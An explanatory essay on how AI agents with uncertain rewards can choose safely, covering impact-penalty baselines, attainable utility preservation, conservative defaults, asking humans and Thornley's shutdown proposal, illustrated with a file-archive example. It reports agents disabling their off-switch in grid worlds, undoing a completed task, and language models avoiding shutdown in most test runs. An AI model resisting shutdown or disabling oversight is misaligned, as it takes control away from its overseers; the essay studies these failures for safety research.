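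The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. This baseline is easy to record, and it works well if only the agent changes anything. Otherwise, it gives the agent a reason to stop changes that the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt.

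They scored behaviour from 0 (the agent takes the dish) to 1 (it leaves the dish alone) and averaged over 20 runs. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8. Two penalties brought the score down to 0 when the baseline was the starting state. One measures how many states become harder to reach, and the other how much reward the agent could still obtain under various reward functions. Agents with either penalty scored close to 1 when the baseline allowed for changes the agent had not caused. The researchers had tried eight penalty strengths and kept the best, so poor tuning doesn't explain the failure.

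The starting state is even less suitable as a default for inertia, because it isn't an act. Once someone has deleted a file, the agent may be unable to restore the archive.

Another baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted, including everything that other people and natural processes would have done. Marklund and colleagues use the value of the world without the agent as their threshold for harm. The further a result falls from that threshold towards the value of a world unrelated to human wishes, the more catastrophic they consider it.

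A 48-by-48 grid illustrates this. People have already moved the world towards a good square and are still moving it that way. Without the agent, the world is worth about 7.8, on a scale where an unrelated world is worth 0. About 4.1 of that comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from what they go on to do. An agent that froze the starting state would lose the 3.7. The figures depend on assumptions the researchers chose for illustration, but they show that the two baselines can be far apart in value.

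Penalizing an agent for deviations from what would have happened without it can lead it to undo a completed task. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

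An agent that combines inertia with maximality would not do this if every candidate reward function scored the intact vase higher, because they would all favor leaving the vase where it was. The behavior comes from a penalty that counts improvements as deviations. Inertia still requires the agent to know what would have happened if the agent had not been there. After managing the archive for a year, it can hardly say which files the owners would otherwise have kept.

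### Doing nothing from the present step

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which avoids both failures. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state. Each change counts only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. This baseline is also the closest to what inertia requires, since doing nothing now is usually an act the agent can carry out.

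Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent can expect under auxiliary reward *i* if it takes act *a* in state *s* and then pursues that reward. The penalty for *a* is the sum over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|. The agent divides this by a scale factor, multiplies it by a chosen strength and subtracts it from the main reward. The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the correct one.

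Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids with 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The agent could push a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase and put it back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which baselines led to the best outcome in each grid with the rest of the method unchanged.

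| Baseline | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World at the start | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| World had the agent never acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing from the present step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers designed them to expose particular failures. The agents in the table also had perfect models of their surroundings. The results are better evidence that the first two baselines fail as expected than that the third is safe.

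Stepwise inaction has problems of its own. When the agent is driving a car, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the baseline is a crash and the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, as Krakovna and colleagues note. Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline.

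The off-switch grid shows how large this error can be. The agent has two steps to disable the switch before it is shut down. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so there is hardly any difference between disabling and waiting in a one-step comparison. For an auxiliary reward that gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, Turner and colleagues calculate that this comparison produces a penalty of 1. The penalty should be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. At their setting of γ = 0.996, that is 250.

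To correct this, the agent can predict what would happen if it took the act and then did nothing for several steps, and compare that with doing nothing from the beginning. But this makes acts that need a follow-up look bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but cannot plan its landing. They also describe an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it did nothing more, the wind would blow over a vase, so it is penalised for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door behind it does not offset the penalty.

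Inertia would permit closing the door, because an intact vase is better than a broken one. But it might never permit opening the door if that step is evaluated on the assumption that the agent will do nothing afterwards. The designer has to specify both the default and what follows the first step.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, for much the same reasons as the earlier papers, and penalises only changes for the worse. When Turner and colleagues made their own penalty ignore improvements, the agent disabled its off-switch, because staying on made it better able to earn every auxiliary reward and the modified penalty did not discourage that.

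### A guarantee that rests on the default

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to language models. It replaces the auxiliary rewards with overseers, which score each proposed act and can be smaller models. The penalty for an act is the sum of how far each overseer's score for that act differs from its score for the default. The agent picks the act that maximizes the agent's own score minus λ times this penalty.

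After each step, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and adds to λ a fixed multiple of the loss minus a target. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after a harmful step and less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually settles at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. This holds because once λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any possible gain, so the agent takes the default everywhere and the losses stop.

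The last step requires the default to be available in every state and to have a loss of exactly 0. If the default instead has a loss of 0.2 each time and the target is 0.1, every step's loss exceeds the target once λ is large enough for the agent to take the default everywhere. The system then raises λ further in response to the default's own loss, and the higher λ keeps the agent at the default.

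Overman and Bayati tested the method on games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with human labels for ethical violations such as theft and deception. These games have no "do nothing" option. The researchers therefore took as the default whichever of the roughly five available acts involved the fewest violations, according to a language model. In one game, they played 100 steps in each of ten runs:

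| Rule | Violation rate | Average game reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Violation rates came close to the targets, and the loosest target caused no detectable drop in reward over ten runs. The zero in the first row is true by definition. The loss counts only violations beyond the fewest available in each situation, and the default is the act with the fewest violations. If every option involves stealing, the default steals and still has a loss of 0. Choosing the least bad act is reasonable in a game where the player has to move, but that act may still be bad.

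Choosing the least harmful act as the default also requires a trusted measure of harm. An archive agent that cannot tell whether deleting files or wasting space is worse has no such measure, so it would face the same ambiguity that the default was meant to settle.

### The existing plan and shutting down

Bewley's first version of inertia uses the agent's existing plan as the default, provided the agent can still carry it out. The agent knows what the plan was, and other people may have relied on it. A plan chosen by someone competent may also reflect considerations missing from the list of candidates.

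The existing plan can be ambiguous in the same way as the reward. When the owners set up the job, "run the clean-up every night" and "delete files that have a second copy" described the same behaviour. Once the archive contains files with no second copy, the default deletes them under the first description but not under the second. The owners probably meant the second, but the agent cannot infer this from the job's history.

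Shutting down is easier to define, and a designer can often arrange for it to be possible in every situation. It also stops the agent from acting further, which limits the harm if the true reward is one that nobody listed. In the archive it amounts to Leave, provided the clean-up job stops too. Shutting down is a poor default for a car in the fast lane, or for a system that people depend on from minute to minute.

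Making shutdown the default doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept it. Suppose the owners order the agent to stop when it has compressed half the files. If finishing the work would score higher than stopping, whether the reward is free space or records kept, inertia allows the agent to ignore the order. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same pattern with penalties measured against a world in which the agent never acts. Agents penalised only for losses of reachability or attainable reward disabled the off-switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. But penalising every change also makes it harder for an agent to make improvements.

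With inertia, the designer can add a candidate reward that scores ignoring an order below obeying it. Under the full weight set, that candidate alone blocks a switch from obeying to ignoring. The designer can also keep shutdown outside the rule, so that an order to stop takes effect without any comparison of scores. This seems safer because it doesn't depend on the agent scoring its own obedience correctly.

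### Improving on an expert's policy

If a person already does the task acceptably, the agent can take that person's policy as its default and look for improvements. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, with non-negative weights that the learner doesn't know. The features correspond to candidate rewards, and the possible weights to the full weight set. If *e* is the expert's policy, the learner looks for the policy π that achieves

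max over π of min over *w* of [*S*(π, *w*) − *S*(*e*, *w*)].

The expression in brackets is the learner's margin over the expert under the weighting *w*. The formula picks the policy whose smallest margin is largest. This is the worst-case rule from the previous section, corrected to measure gains from the default.

Copying the expert gives a margin of 0 under every weighting, so the largest worst-case margin, *m*, is never negative. If *m* is positive, the learner's policy scores at least *m* higher than the expert's under every weighting, so it meets the inertia condition. If *m* is 0, no policy scores higher than the expert's under every weighting. With mixtures allowed, the expert's policy is then E-admissible, as the previous section showed. Under inertia, the learner then keeps the expert's policy, while the formula also allows any other policy that never scores lower.

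Suppose the expert in the archive always chooses Leave. Compress's smallest margin over Leave is 1. A mixture that chooses Compress with probability 18/19 and Duplicate with probability 1/19 has an expected margin of 28/19 (about 1.47) under both candidates, so the formula gives the mixture. Inertia allows either Compress or the mixture. If the expert always chooses Delete instead, *m* is 0 and the agent keeps Delete under inertia.

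Changing the units can change the policy the formula gives, though it cannot change whether *m* is positive. If the designer counts records in units a tenth as large, the resulting policy is to choose Compress about 92% of the time and Delete the other 8%. A designer who cannot compare the candidates' units should therefore use inertia's yes-or-no test instead.

Demonstrations may also not show what the default is in the situations where the agent needs one. In training, the archive's expert merged damaged copies but never faced a nearly full disk, so the examples don't show what the expert would do then, just as they don't show which reward is right. And if the expert avoids compression for a reason missing from the list, an agent that compresses to "improve" on the expert's policy loses the benefit of what the expert knew.

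*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) applies the same idea when the reward is known but the effects of acts are not. The method compares each new policy with a baseline policy under every model of the environment that fits the data, and chooses the policy whose smallest advantage is largest. The agent can then improve on the baseline where its model is accurate and follow the baseline elsewhere.

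The formula looks almost the same as Syed and Schapire's, with models in place of weightings, but it is much harder to solve. A policy's score is linear in the reward weights but not in a model's probabilities, which multiply together over several steps. Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and they offer an approximation.

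*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also deals mainly with uncertainty about the environment. Its idealised agent has a set of world-models and maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. At any step, the agent may defer to a mentor, who can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero. Under an assumption about the models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is also very unlikely to cause certain kinds of unprecedented event.

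A live mentor, who can respond to new situations, avoids the problem with recorded demonstrations. But Cohen and Hutter's agent receives a reward as it acts, so experience helps it discard bad models. The archive agent gets no such signal, so even after it deletes a file, everything it was taught still fits both possible rewards, free space and records kept.

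## Alternatives to staying with the default

An undecided agent can apply a second criterion, pick at random, or ask somebody. The best-known second criteria rank options by their worst case, which makes sense only if the candidate rewards share a scale. Picking at random needs neither a common scale nor a default, but the agent may end up choosing Delete. Asking can work better than either when somebody knows the answer, though the agent still needs something to do while it waits.

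### Levi's appeal to security

E-admissibility often permits several acts, and Levi adds a second test to choose among them. An act's security level is the worst result it could have, and the agent takes the E-admissible act with the highest security level. In the archive, with the full weight set, an act's security level is its lowest score under any candidate. When all four acts are available, the agent takes Compress, whose lowest score is 1, over Delete and Duplicate, which can each score −8.

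Levi's procedure applies security only after E-admissibility, so security cannot reinstate an act that E-admissibility has excluded. The table compares this procedure with the worst-case rule, which applies to every available act.

| Available acts | Security among E-admissible acts | Worst-case rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave, Delete | Leave | Leave |
| Leave, Delete, Duplicate | Delete or Duplicate | Leave |
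| All four | Compress | Compress |

In the first row the agent leaves the files alone. Once it can also duplicate them, Leave is no longer E-admissible, and the two remaining acts tie at −8. The agent may then delete the files, although nothing about Delete has changed. So a designer cannot rely on the security test to keep the agent away from large losses, because E-admissibility may have already ruled out the safest act.

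The agent's choice also depends on the units. If the designer counts records in units ten times as large, Delete's worst score goes from −8 to −0.8 and the agent deletes the files. If the units are a tenth as large, the worst score becomes −80 and the agent duplicates them. The first stage, E-admissibility with the full weight set, permits the same acts in all three cases, so the dependence on units comes from the security test.

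### Unanimity first, then the worst case

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe a decision maker with two rankings. The first contains the preferences that the decision maker could convince any reasonable person to share, and it may leave some options unranked. The second contains the preferences that nobody could convince the decision maker to give up, and it is complete because the decision maker eventually has to choose. They compare the two rankings to criminal and civil law. A criminal court that cannot prove guilt falls back on "not guilty", much as inertia falls back on the default, whereas a civil court has no obvious default and must still rule for one side.

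Both rankings satisfy some basic conditions, including transitivity. The first also satisfies independence, and the second satisfies a weaker version of it, which covers only mixtures with constant acts, meaning acts that are worth the same in every state. Two further axioms connect them:

- Consistency: if the first ranking puts one act at least as high as another, so does the second.
- Caution: if the first ranking does not put an act at least as high as some constant act, the second puts the constant act at least as high.

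Gilboa and colleagues prove that these axioms hold exactly when a single set of probability distributions generates both rankings. The first ranks one act at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The second ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set.

Caution and Consistency together imply that the second ranking values an act at exactly its lowest expected utility, *m*. This follows from comparing the act with a constant act worth *c*. If *c* is at most *m*, the act does at least as well as the constant act under every distribution, so Consistency ranks it at least as high. If *c* is above *m*, the constant act does better under some distribution, so Caution ranks the constant act at least as high.

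In the archive, an act is constant if it scores the same under both candidates. Leave is constant, with a score of 0. The first ranking puts Compress above Leave and leaves every other pair of the original acts unranked. The second ranking puts Compress first at 1, Leave next at 0, and Delete and Duplicate last at −8.

The unanimity stage hardly affects what the agent does. If one act scores higher than another under every weighting in a closed set, its lowest score is also higher, so the worst-case rule alone would make the same choice. The main use of unanimity is to let the owners see which choices would hold under any weighting. It can also break ties. A fair toss between Delete and Duplicate scores 1 under both candidates, so it ties with Compress in the worst-case ranking, even though Compress scores 2 under free space. Gilboa and colleagues deliberately allow these ties, since their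 Consistency condition requires the worst-case ranking to preserve only "at least as good" judgements. A designer would do well to use unanimity to break such ties.

Like any rule that uses the worst case, the two-stage rule does not give each candidate a veto, and its choice depends on where each candidate's scale starts. Gilboa and colleagues avoid the problem of scales by assuming one agreed utility function and uncertainty only about probabilities. They note that one can always recast an unsettled taste as an unsettled belief about one's own well-being, but that this is not always natural. It works for someone renting a car who doesn't know how much they will drive, but is more strained for someone who knows a restaurant well and cannot decide between steak and lobster.

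Caution is also extreme, as they acknowledge. The agent would choose an act that scores 0 under all 100 candidates over one that scores 1 under 99 of them and −0.01 under the other. One remedy is to drop Caution and take the worst case over a smaller set of weightings than the one that defines unanimity, which makes the agent bolder. For example, if Compress is unavailable and the second stage uses only weights on free space from 0.45 to 0.6, Delete's lowest score is 0.1 and the agent deletes the files.

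### Picking at random

Maximality and E-admissibility both allow the agent to pick arbitrarily from the permitted set. The agent then needs no default, and with the full weight set it needs no common unit. But this is the least cautious way to choose. In the four-act archive, two of the three acts that both rules permit score −8 under one candidate, so an agent that gives each of the three an equal chance has a two-in-three chance of taking one of those two.

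The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses random choice more specifically, in a proposal for agents that do not resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Thornley's problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that this is hard if the agent cares only about what follows, and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under some further assumptions, such as transitive preferences, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

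So the agent should have no preference about when it shuts down. Complete preferences make this nearly impossible because, as in the small-improvement test, a slight improvement to one option breaks indifference. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. A useful money-making agent prefers a long trajectory that earns 2 dollars to an equally long one that earns 1 dollar. If it is indifferent between the 1-dollar trajectory and some shorter one, it must prefer the 2-dollar trajectory to the shorter one, which gives it a reason to delay shutdown. An agent with incomplete preferences can still prefer 2 dollars to 1 while finding the shorter trajectory incomparable with both.

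Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice, so an agent that sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other lacks a preference between them. An agent that follows inertia, by contrast, reliably keeps its default trajectory, so by this definition it prefers that trajectory. If its default is to carry on working, inertia may keep it running when its owners want it to stop.

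### Why random choice is not enough to protect the button

An agent that chose at random between incomparable acts would sometimes block the button. Suppose it can spend its first step working, which earns 1 point, or blocking the button, which earns nothing. If it is still running at the second step, it earns 2 more points. The chance that someone shuts it down before the second step is 90% if it works and 10% if it blocks the button. Its expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 points for working and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for blocking.

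An agent that maximises its expected total blocks the button. Thornley's second principle, timestep dominance, compares the two acts separately for each possible time of shutdown. If shutdown comes early, working earns 1 and blocking earns 0. If it comes late, working earns 3 and blocking earns 2. Working is better in both cases, so the agent works instead of blocking the button.

Requiring unanimity among candidate rewards would not give this result. Suppose the candidates agree about points but each adds a different number *c* to the value of late shutdown. The value of working minus the value of blocking is then (1.2 + 0.1*c*) − (1.8 + 0.9*c*) = −0.6 − 0.8*c*, which is positive only when *c* is below −0.75. If some candidates have a *c* below −0.75 and others have one above it, the acts are incomparable. Inertia would then keep the agent from blocking the button only if working were the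 default. Timestep dominance needs no default, but it does require that the agent lose something by blocking. Otherwise, neither act dominates the other.

To train such agents, Thornley proposes reducing the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. In a simplified version with invented numbers, training runs come in pairs, and each run can be short or long. The best behaviour at either length earns 1 point, but the second run earns only 0.9 if it repeats the first run's length. An agent that always chooses the long trajectory earns 1.9 points per pair. An agent that cannot remember the first run does best by tossing a fair coin to choose each length, which earns 1.95 points per pair on average.

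Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to near-optimal usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is roughly how well an agent does given the length of its trajectory, and neutrality is how evenly it spreads its choices across different lengths. So the training can work in a simple setting, but a grid world is very different from the environment of a language model with access to its own shutdown script.

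Tests on language models have used ordinary commercial models, without this training. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other lowered its rate to 2%. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused at least some of it.

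### Objections to the shutdown proposal

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, including this one, impose a high "safety tax" in the form of worse performance. For example, timestep dominance means the agent will not spend even a moment fitting a cover to stop people from pressing the button by accident, because the effort leaves it slightly worse off at every possible time of shutdown. How much this matters depends on how often an agent needs to protect its own running time to do useful work.

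Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown. If an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, it may be good for the agent to encourage people to shut it down.

Another objection is that the agent may not need incomplete preferences. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked, and explains this by distinguishing conditional from unconditional preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) develops a version of this idea by splitting an act's score into one part for whether the agent shuts down and another for the task. The shutdown part has to depend on the human's order, because no fixed value would make the agent both stop when told to stop and keep running when told to run. The agent then follows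 either order, provided the bonus for obeying exceeds anything it could gain from the task.

Since gains from many tasks can add up to any amount, Benavoli and colleagues put obedience first and let the task decide only between equally obedient acts. This lexicographic order leaves no two acts incomparable, so it solves the shutdown problem as they define it without random choice. But they leave open how to build it into a real system, and they warn that an agent may fail to learn it from examples, particularly if the examples don't record whether the human had ordered a shutdown. Thornley's method has at least been tested in grid worlds.

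### Asking a human

In the assistance game that Benavoli and colleagues study, a robot that is undecided between carrying out a new act and doing nothing can defer to a human. The human either approves the act or switches the robot off. Switching it off keeps the status quo, as doing nothing would. The robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences, which it has to learn from examples of the human's choices.

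Suppose first that the human has a single utility function, and that the new act is equally likely to gain 4 points or lose 4. Acting and doing nothing both have an expected gain of 0. If the robot asks the human, who always answers correctly, it gains 4 half the time and does nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 2. In general, choosing between two acts after learning their values is worth at least as much, on average, as choosing beforehand. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the expected gain from asking is 2 − 4*e*. But if the robot is already certain that the act gains 4, asking reduces the expected gain from 4 to 4(1 − *e*), so the robot does better by acting on its own.

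With several utilities, each option's payoff is a list of numbers, one for each utility. The robot can then rule out deferring only if deferring is dominated, meaning that another option is better on every utility. The human follows inertia with the robot's status quo as the default, so they approve the new act only if it beats the status quo on every utility. Proposition 5 gives the results for this case, and the table lists them beside those for a single utility. "Error-prone" means that random noise affects the human's comparisons.

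| Human | Robot | Deferring, one utility | Deferring, several utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Certain | As good as the best alternative | Never dominated |
| Error-prone | Certain | Never optimal | Always dominated |
| Rational | Uncertain | Always optimal | Never dominated |
| Error-prone | Uncertain | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

Benavoli and colleagues limit the results in the last column to cases where one act is strictly better than the other. Otherwise, they say, the robot remains undecided and takes no action. An example shows why this limit is necessary. Suppose a new act gains 4 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1, independently on each of two utilities. Acting has an expected gain of 3.5 on each. A perfectly rational human approves the act only when it gains on both, which happens 81% of the time, so deferring has an expected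 gain of 3.24 on each. Acting therefore dominates deferring, even though the human makes no mistakes and the robot is uncertain.

The claim that deferring to an error-prone human is always dominated needs the same limit. If Leave is the status quo and the owners mistakenly approve Delete 30% of the time, asking them gives an expected score of 3 under free space and −2.4 under records kept. Neither Delete nor Leave scores higher than asking under both.

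Asking the owners does not remove the problem of the default if, as assumed here, people keep the status quo when they find two acts incomparable. Owners who are undecided between freeing space and keeping records will refuse a proposal to delete the files, but they will also refuse a proposal to stop a clean-up job that is already running.

### What happens when people have to choose

Owners who cannot say "I can't decide" will give answers that look like mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues model a rational person with two utilities who has to pick one of two options. The person weighs the utilities with a weight that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. If the average weight on the first utility is *t*, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are one option's leads over the other, the probability of choosing that option is approximately

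Φ([*td*₁ + (1 − *t*)*d*₂] / (τ|*d*₁ − *d*₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much the weight varies.

Delete leads Leave by 10 under one utility and trails it by 8 under the other. With *t* = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of Φ(1/1.8), or about 71%, that the person chooses Delete, and 29% that they choose Leave. Compress leads Leave by 2 and 1, so the person chooses Compress almost every time. A robot that assumes a single utility would conclude that its owner slightly prefers Delete and chooses rather carelessly. If it also trusts its estimate completely, it has no reason to ask before deleting.

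Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who rate pairs of answers to train language models generally have to pick one, and they call this procedure flawed from the start. Such data can therefore hide incomparability, but the robot stops asking only if it also ignores its own uncertainty. Letting people say that they cannot choose would help, but the designer would still need to know why. A wrong choice loses little if the two acts are merely too close to tell apart, whereas a wrong choice about Delete can lose 8.

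A simulation by Benavoli and colleagues tests how estimating uncertainty affects a robot's choice between acting, doing nothing and deferring. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated a random utility function and gave the robot 30 noisy preferences drawn from it. One version of the robot used only its best estimate of the utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Three versions that estimated their uncertainty in different ways all deferred in some runs, and the differences between them were fairly small. Each run had a single utility function, so the simulation supports estimating uncertainty but does not test Proposition 5.

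### Costly questions and wrong answers

Asking takes people's time. When deferring carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, and an uncertain one defers only if the expected benefit makes up for the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value supervising the robot should not penalise it for sending messages.

Under inertia, even a small penalty for asking can rule out a question, depending on how the agent phrases it. Suppose one of the archive's two candidates is exactly right, the owners know which, and asking subtracts *c* points under either. If the agent asks "May I delete the old files?", the owners agree if free space is right and refuse if records kept is right. The question therefore scores 10 − *c* under free space and −*c* under records kept. Inertia forbids the question because −*c* is below Leave's score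 of 0 for any positive *c*.

If the agent instead asks "Should I delete the files or duplicate them?", the owners pick the better act whichever candidate is correct. Asking then scores 10 − *c* under both candidates, so it beats Leave if *c* is below 10 and Compress if *c* is below 8. An agent that follows inertia should therefore ask what its owners want before it asks for permission to do one particular thing.

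Asking works even if the owners are fairly unreliable. If they name the wrong act with probability *e*, asking scores 10 − 18*e* − *c* under both candidates. With *c* = 1, it beats Compress under both as long as the owners are wrong less than about 39% of the time. These are expected scores, though, and a wrong answer could still destroy the only copies. If the owners' true trade-off is an even blend of space and records, they would want Compress anyway, and asking wastes time.

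Some errors will be systematic rather than random. In the assistance game, the human has no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to satisfy the human's preferences. If several owners want different things, each may have a reason to exaggerate. An honest owner can also be wrong about the facts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can fail when the human and the machine hold different beliefs about the world. For example, an owner who doesn't know that the old software can't open compressed files may approve Compress, and would give the same answer if asked again.

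The agent also has to do something until the owners reply. If the clean-up job keeps running, the files may be gone before they answer. A designer who relies on questions should make the job pause whenever the agent asks one, even if pausing scores worse than continuing under some candidate rewards.

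## Making a sequence of choices

An agent that looks after an archive makes many decisions, and a rule that handles each of them sensibly can still produce a bad sequence. Under inertia, the agent can refuse two steps that, taken together, would be better under every candidate reward. If it chooses freely among maximal acts, a series of permitted steps can lead it to an act that is worse under every candidate reward than one it already had. Whether these failures happen depends on what the agent compares, what it remembers and what it foresees.

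### Approving steps or approving plans

Suppose the agent can delete a batch of old error logs, which scores 3 under free space and −1 under records kept, written (3, −1). It can also use some of the room to make second copies of the most fragile records, which scores (−1, 3). If the scores are additive, doing both gives (2, 2). With Leave as the default and the full weight set, inertia forbids each step on its own, because each scores below 0 under one candidate, but allows the two together.

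Approving the pair is not enough, because the agent also has to finish it. Once it has deleted the logs it stands at (3, −1), and making the copies would cost 1 point under free space. Kikuti and colleagues distinguish three kinds of planner, which behave differently here if each treats the current state of the disk as its default:

- A resolute planner commits itself to a complete plan at the start and carries it out. It ends at (2, 2).
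- A consequentialist planner counts only on later choices that it would actually make when the time came. It refuses both steps and ends at (0, 0), as with Monday's and Tuesday's offers in the section on inertia.
- A myopic planner ignores its future choices. It may set out on the plan to do both, change its mind after deleting the logs, and end at (3, −1).

Bewley's first version of inertia avoids this problem because the default is the agent's existing plan. After deleting the logs, the agent's default is to make the copies. Stopping would gain 1 point under free space and lose 3 under records kept, so the agent continues. The designer has to store the plan, because the state of the disk doesn't show what the agent was about to do.

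The owners can still stop the agent between the two steps, which leaves the archive at (3, −1). If they do so with probability *q*, the plan's expected score is (2 + *q*, 2 − 3*q*), and the plan passes despite this risk as long as *q* is below 2/3.

Approving whole plans can also be too lenient. Suppose deleting one folder of old files scores (0.5, −0.4). Combined with Compress, which scores (2, 1), the plan scores (2.5, 0.6) and passes, even though the deletion has nothing to do with the compression. A designer can prevent this by allowing a step into a plan only if the rest of the plan would fail without it. Deleting the logs and copying the records can share a plan because each needs the other. Compress passes alone, so the extra deletion must also pass alone, and it fails.

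### How permitted steps can add up to a loss

Suppose the agent has already compressed the files and later receives two offers to replace its current arrangement, with no penalty for switching. The first offer is Duplicate, at (−8, 10). Duplicate is incomparable with Compress, so an agent that chooses freely among maximal acts may switch. The second offer is a poorer compression program, at (1, 0.5). This is incomparable with Duplicate, so the agent may switch again. After both switches, the agent has an arrangement that scores lower than Compress under both candidates.

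The final loss could be much larger. Any act that scores above −8 under free space is maximal when Duplicate is the only alternative, so the agent could also have moved from Duplicate to an act scoring (−7, −100).

This resembles a money pump, the standard argument against inconsistent preferences. In Bewley's version, a person pays a little to swap A for B, then swaps B for C and C for A, and so loses a little money each round. The archive agent's preferences contain no such cycle. It never prefers the poorer program to Compress, and it could have refused at each step. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls a money pump forcing if the agent's preferences compel it to accept the loss, and non-forcing if they only allow it. An agent is unexploitable if it is safe from forcing pumps, and opportunistic if it is also safe from non-forcing ones. The archive agent is safe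 only from forcing pumps.

Inertia blocks the sequence at its first step, because Duplicate does not score higher than Compress under every weighting. More generally, the agent accepts an act only if it scores higher than the previous one under every weighting, so no series of accepted offers can leave the agent with its original act or a worse one. As Bewley notes, this depends on each accepted act becoming the new default.

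The agent also never ends up with an act worse than one it refused. Suppose it refused act *a* while holding *x*, and ended up with *f*. Every change was an improvement, so *f* is either *x* itself or unanimously preferred to *x*. If *a* were unanimously preferred to *f*, it would also be unanimously preferred to *x*, and the agent would have accepted it. The final act is therefore maximal among all the acts the agent was offered. The agent needs no foresight and no memory beyond its current default, but the result assumes that the candidates and weights stay the same and that each offer is a complete act. It doesn't cover the log deletion, which was only the first half of something better.

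If the agent instead knows which offers may come, Bewley has it choose a plan for responding to them. Some of its successive choices may look intransitive, but it still avoids the money pump because it applies maximality to the plan as a whole. An agent that foresees both offers would reject the plan that ends with the poorer program, since keeping Compress throughout scores higher under both candidates. It might still plan to take Duplicate and keep it.

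### The order of the offers

The drawback of inertia is that the result depends on the order in which offers arrive. Suppose a new act scores (1, 8). An agent at Leave would accept it, since it scores above 0 under both candidates. An agent that has already accepted Compress refuses it, because switching would lose 1 point under free space. If the new act comes first, the agent accepts it and then refuses Compress. Each order ends with a maximal act, but the two results differ by 7 points under records kept.

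This gives power to whoever controls the order of the offers. An owner who cares only about space can first offer an act that scores (9, 0.1), which stops the agent from later accepting one that scores (8, 8), even though most people would probably consider the second a much better compromise. The first act was an improvement under both candidates, so checking the agent's decisions against the rule would reveal no violation.

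The agent can reduce the problem by collecting offers for a while before it accepts any. It then compares all the acts it would prefer over Leave and picks a maximal one by a separate criterion. But the disk keeps filling up while the agent waits, and some offers will still come too late.

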